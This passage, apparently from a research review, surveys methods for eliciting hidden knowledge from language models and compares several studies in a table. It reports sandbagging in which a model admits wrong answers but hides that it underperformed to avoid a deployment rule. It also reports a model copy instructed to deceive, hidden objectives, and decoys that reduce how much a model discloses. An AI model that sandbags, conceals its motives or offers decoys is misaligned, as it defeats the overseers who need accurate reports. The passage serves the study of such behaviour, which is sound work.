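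Barak and colleagues report that confession training at OpenAI improved most results, but confessions seemed to get worse in a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high scorers. This fits the worry, because the judge can check the wrong answers but not the motive.

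*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) replaces the judge with other models. Its training experiment used four copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, one of them instructed to deceive. A peer-prediction method scored their answers without an answer key. Training on 50,000 deceptive answers first lowered a model's accuracy. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using 120,000 pairs, then restored most of the lost accuracy. Like the peer schemes for human forecasters, the method works only as far as the other answers carry information about the truth. If the three copies not told to deceive shared a misconception, the method would not reward a model for correcting it.

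### From planted secrets to facts nobody knows

In all of these experiments, someone knew the answers. The table shows how they knew them and how each experiment was designed to get around the scoring limit.

| Study | Facts kept out of training | How the researchers knew them | Way round the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mallen and colleagues | Right answers to Bob's questions | Answer keys | Internal activity |
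| Canavan and colleagues | Right answers on the target task | Answer keys | Internal activity or hoped-for transfer from easy questions |
| Roger and colleagues | Whether someone had tampered with the readings | Running the code, reference solutions or asking GPT-4 | Internal activity and traces of failed tampering |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Secret words, hidden instructions, personal details | Training or instructions that put them there | Internal activity |
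| Li, Phuong and Tan | Hidden objectives | Instructions they wrote | Hoped-for transfer of honesty |
| OpenAI | Violations of instructions | Tests built to provoke them | Evidence in the confession |
| *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* | Right answers to exam-style questions | Answer keys | Other models' answers |

Testing with planted secrets provides the known answers needed to compare methods. Karvonen and colleagues also defend their tests on the grounds that a model hiding something from its developers is one of the cases developers most want to detect. Mallen and colleagues add that a method can help even if it is no more accurate than existing checks, as long as it makes different mistakes. An engineer who misses 70% of faulty programs and a probe that misses 30% would together miss 21% if their errors were independent, but 30% if the engineer also missed every program the probe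 missed.

On the other hand, planted secrets may be unusually easy to find, because training a model on one narrow topic can leave strong traces in its internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues reduced these traces by using models whose training also included ordinary conversations, but they accept that realistic training changes a model in many more ways. Li, Phuong and Tan wrote their models' objectives in the prompt, whereas a model that acquired an objective during training might be unable to put it into words.

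Models can also reveal less of a secret when they have a plausible substitute to report. Li, Phuong and Tan began Claude Sonnet 4's replies with words like "My secret objective is" and let it continue, which revealed every detail of the hidden objectives. When the instructions also supplied a harmless decoy, the share of true details fell by 40–48% in three of the four tasks, and the model mentioned the decoy in nearly every interview. GPT-4.1 with the self-report training was much less affected. In ordinary use, the answer that the evaluator finds most plausible is often already a decoy.

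The secret-word experiments test whether a method can extract something a model withholds. For facts nobody knows, the method must also avoid reporting what people would believe. The experiments with Bob's errors, surprising truths and faked measurements test this more directly, but their results are weaker and less consistent. All of these experiments use concepts people already have, such as a word or a diamond, whereas ARC worried about models whose concepts don't match ours. So the evidence so far supports using these methods to choose which answers to verify, but not trusting them when nobody can verify the answers.

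Some answers that nobody can check today can be checked later. A developer can record a model's answers about long programs and score them when bugs surface, without planting any bugs. But faulty programs are discovered more often than correct ones are confirmed, so this sample has the same bias as the valves, and the developer would also need to verify some programs chosen at random.
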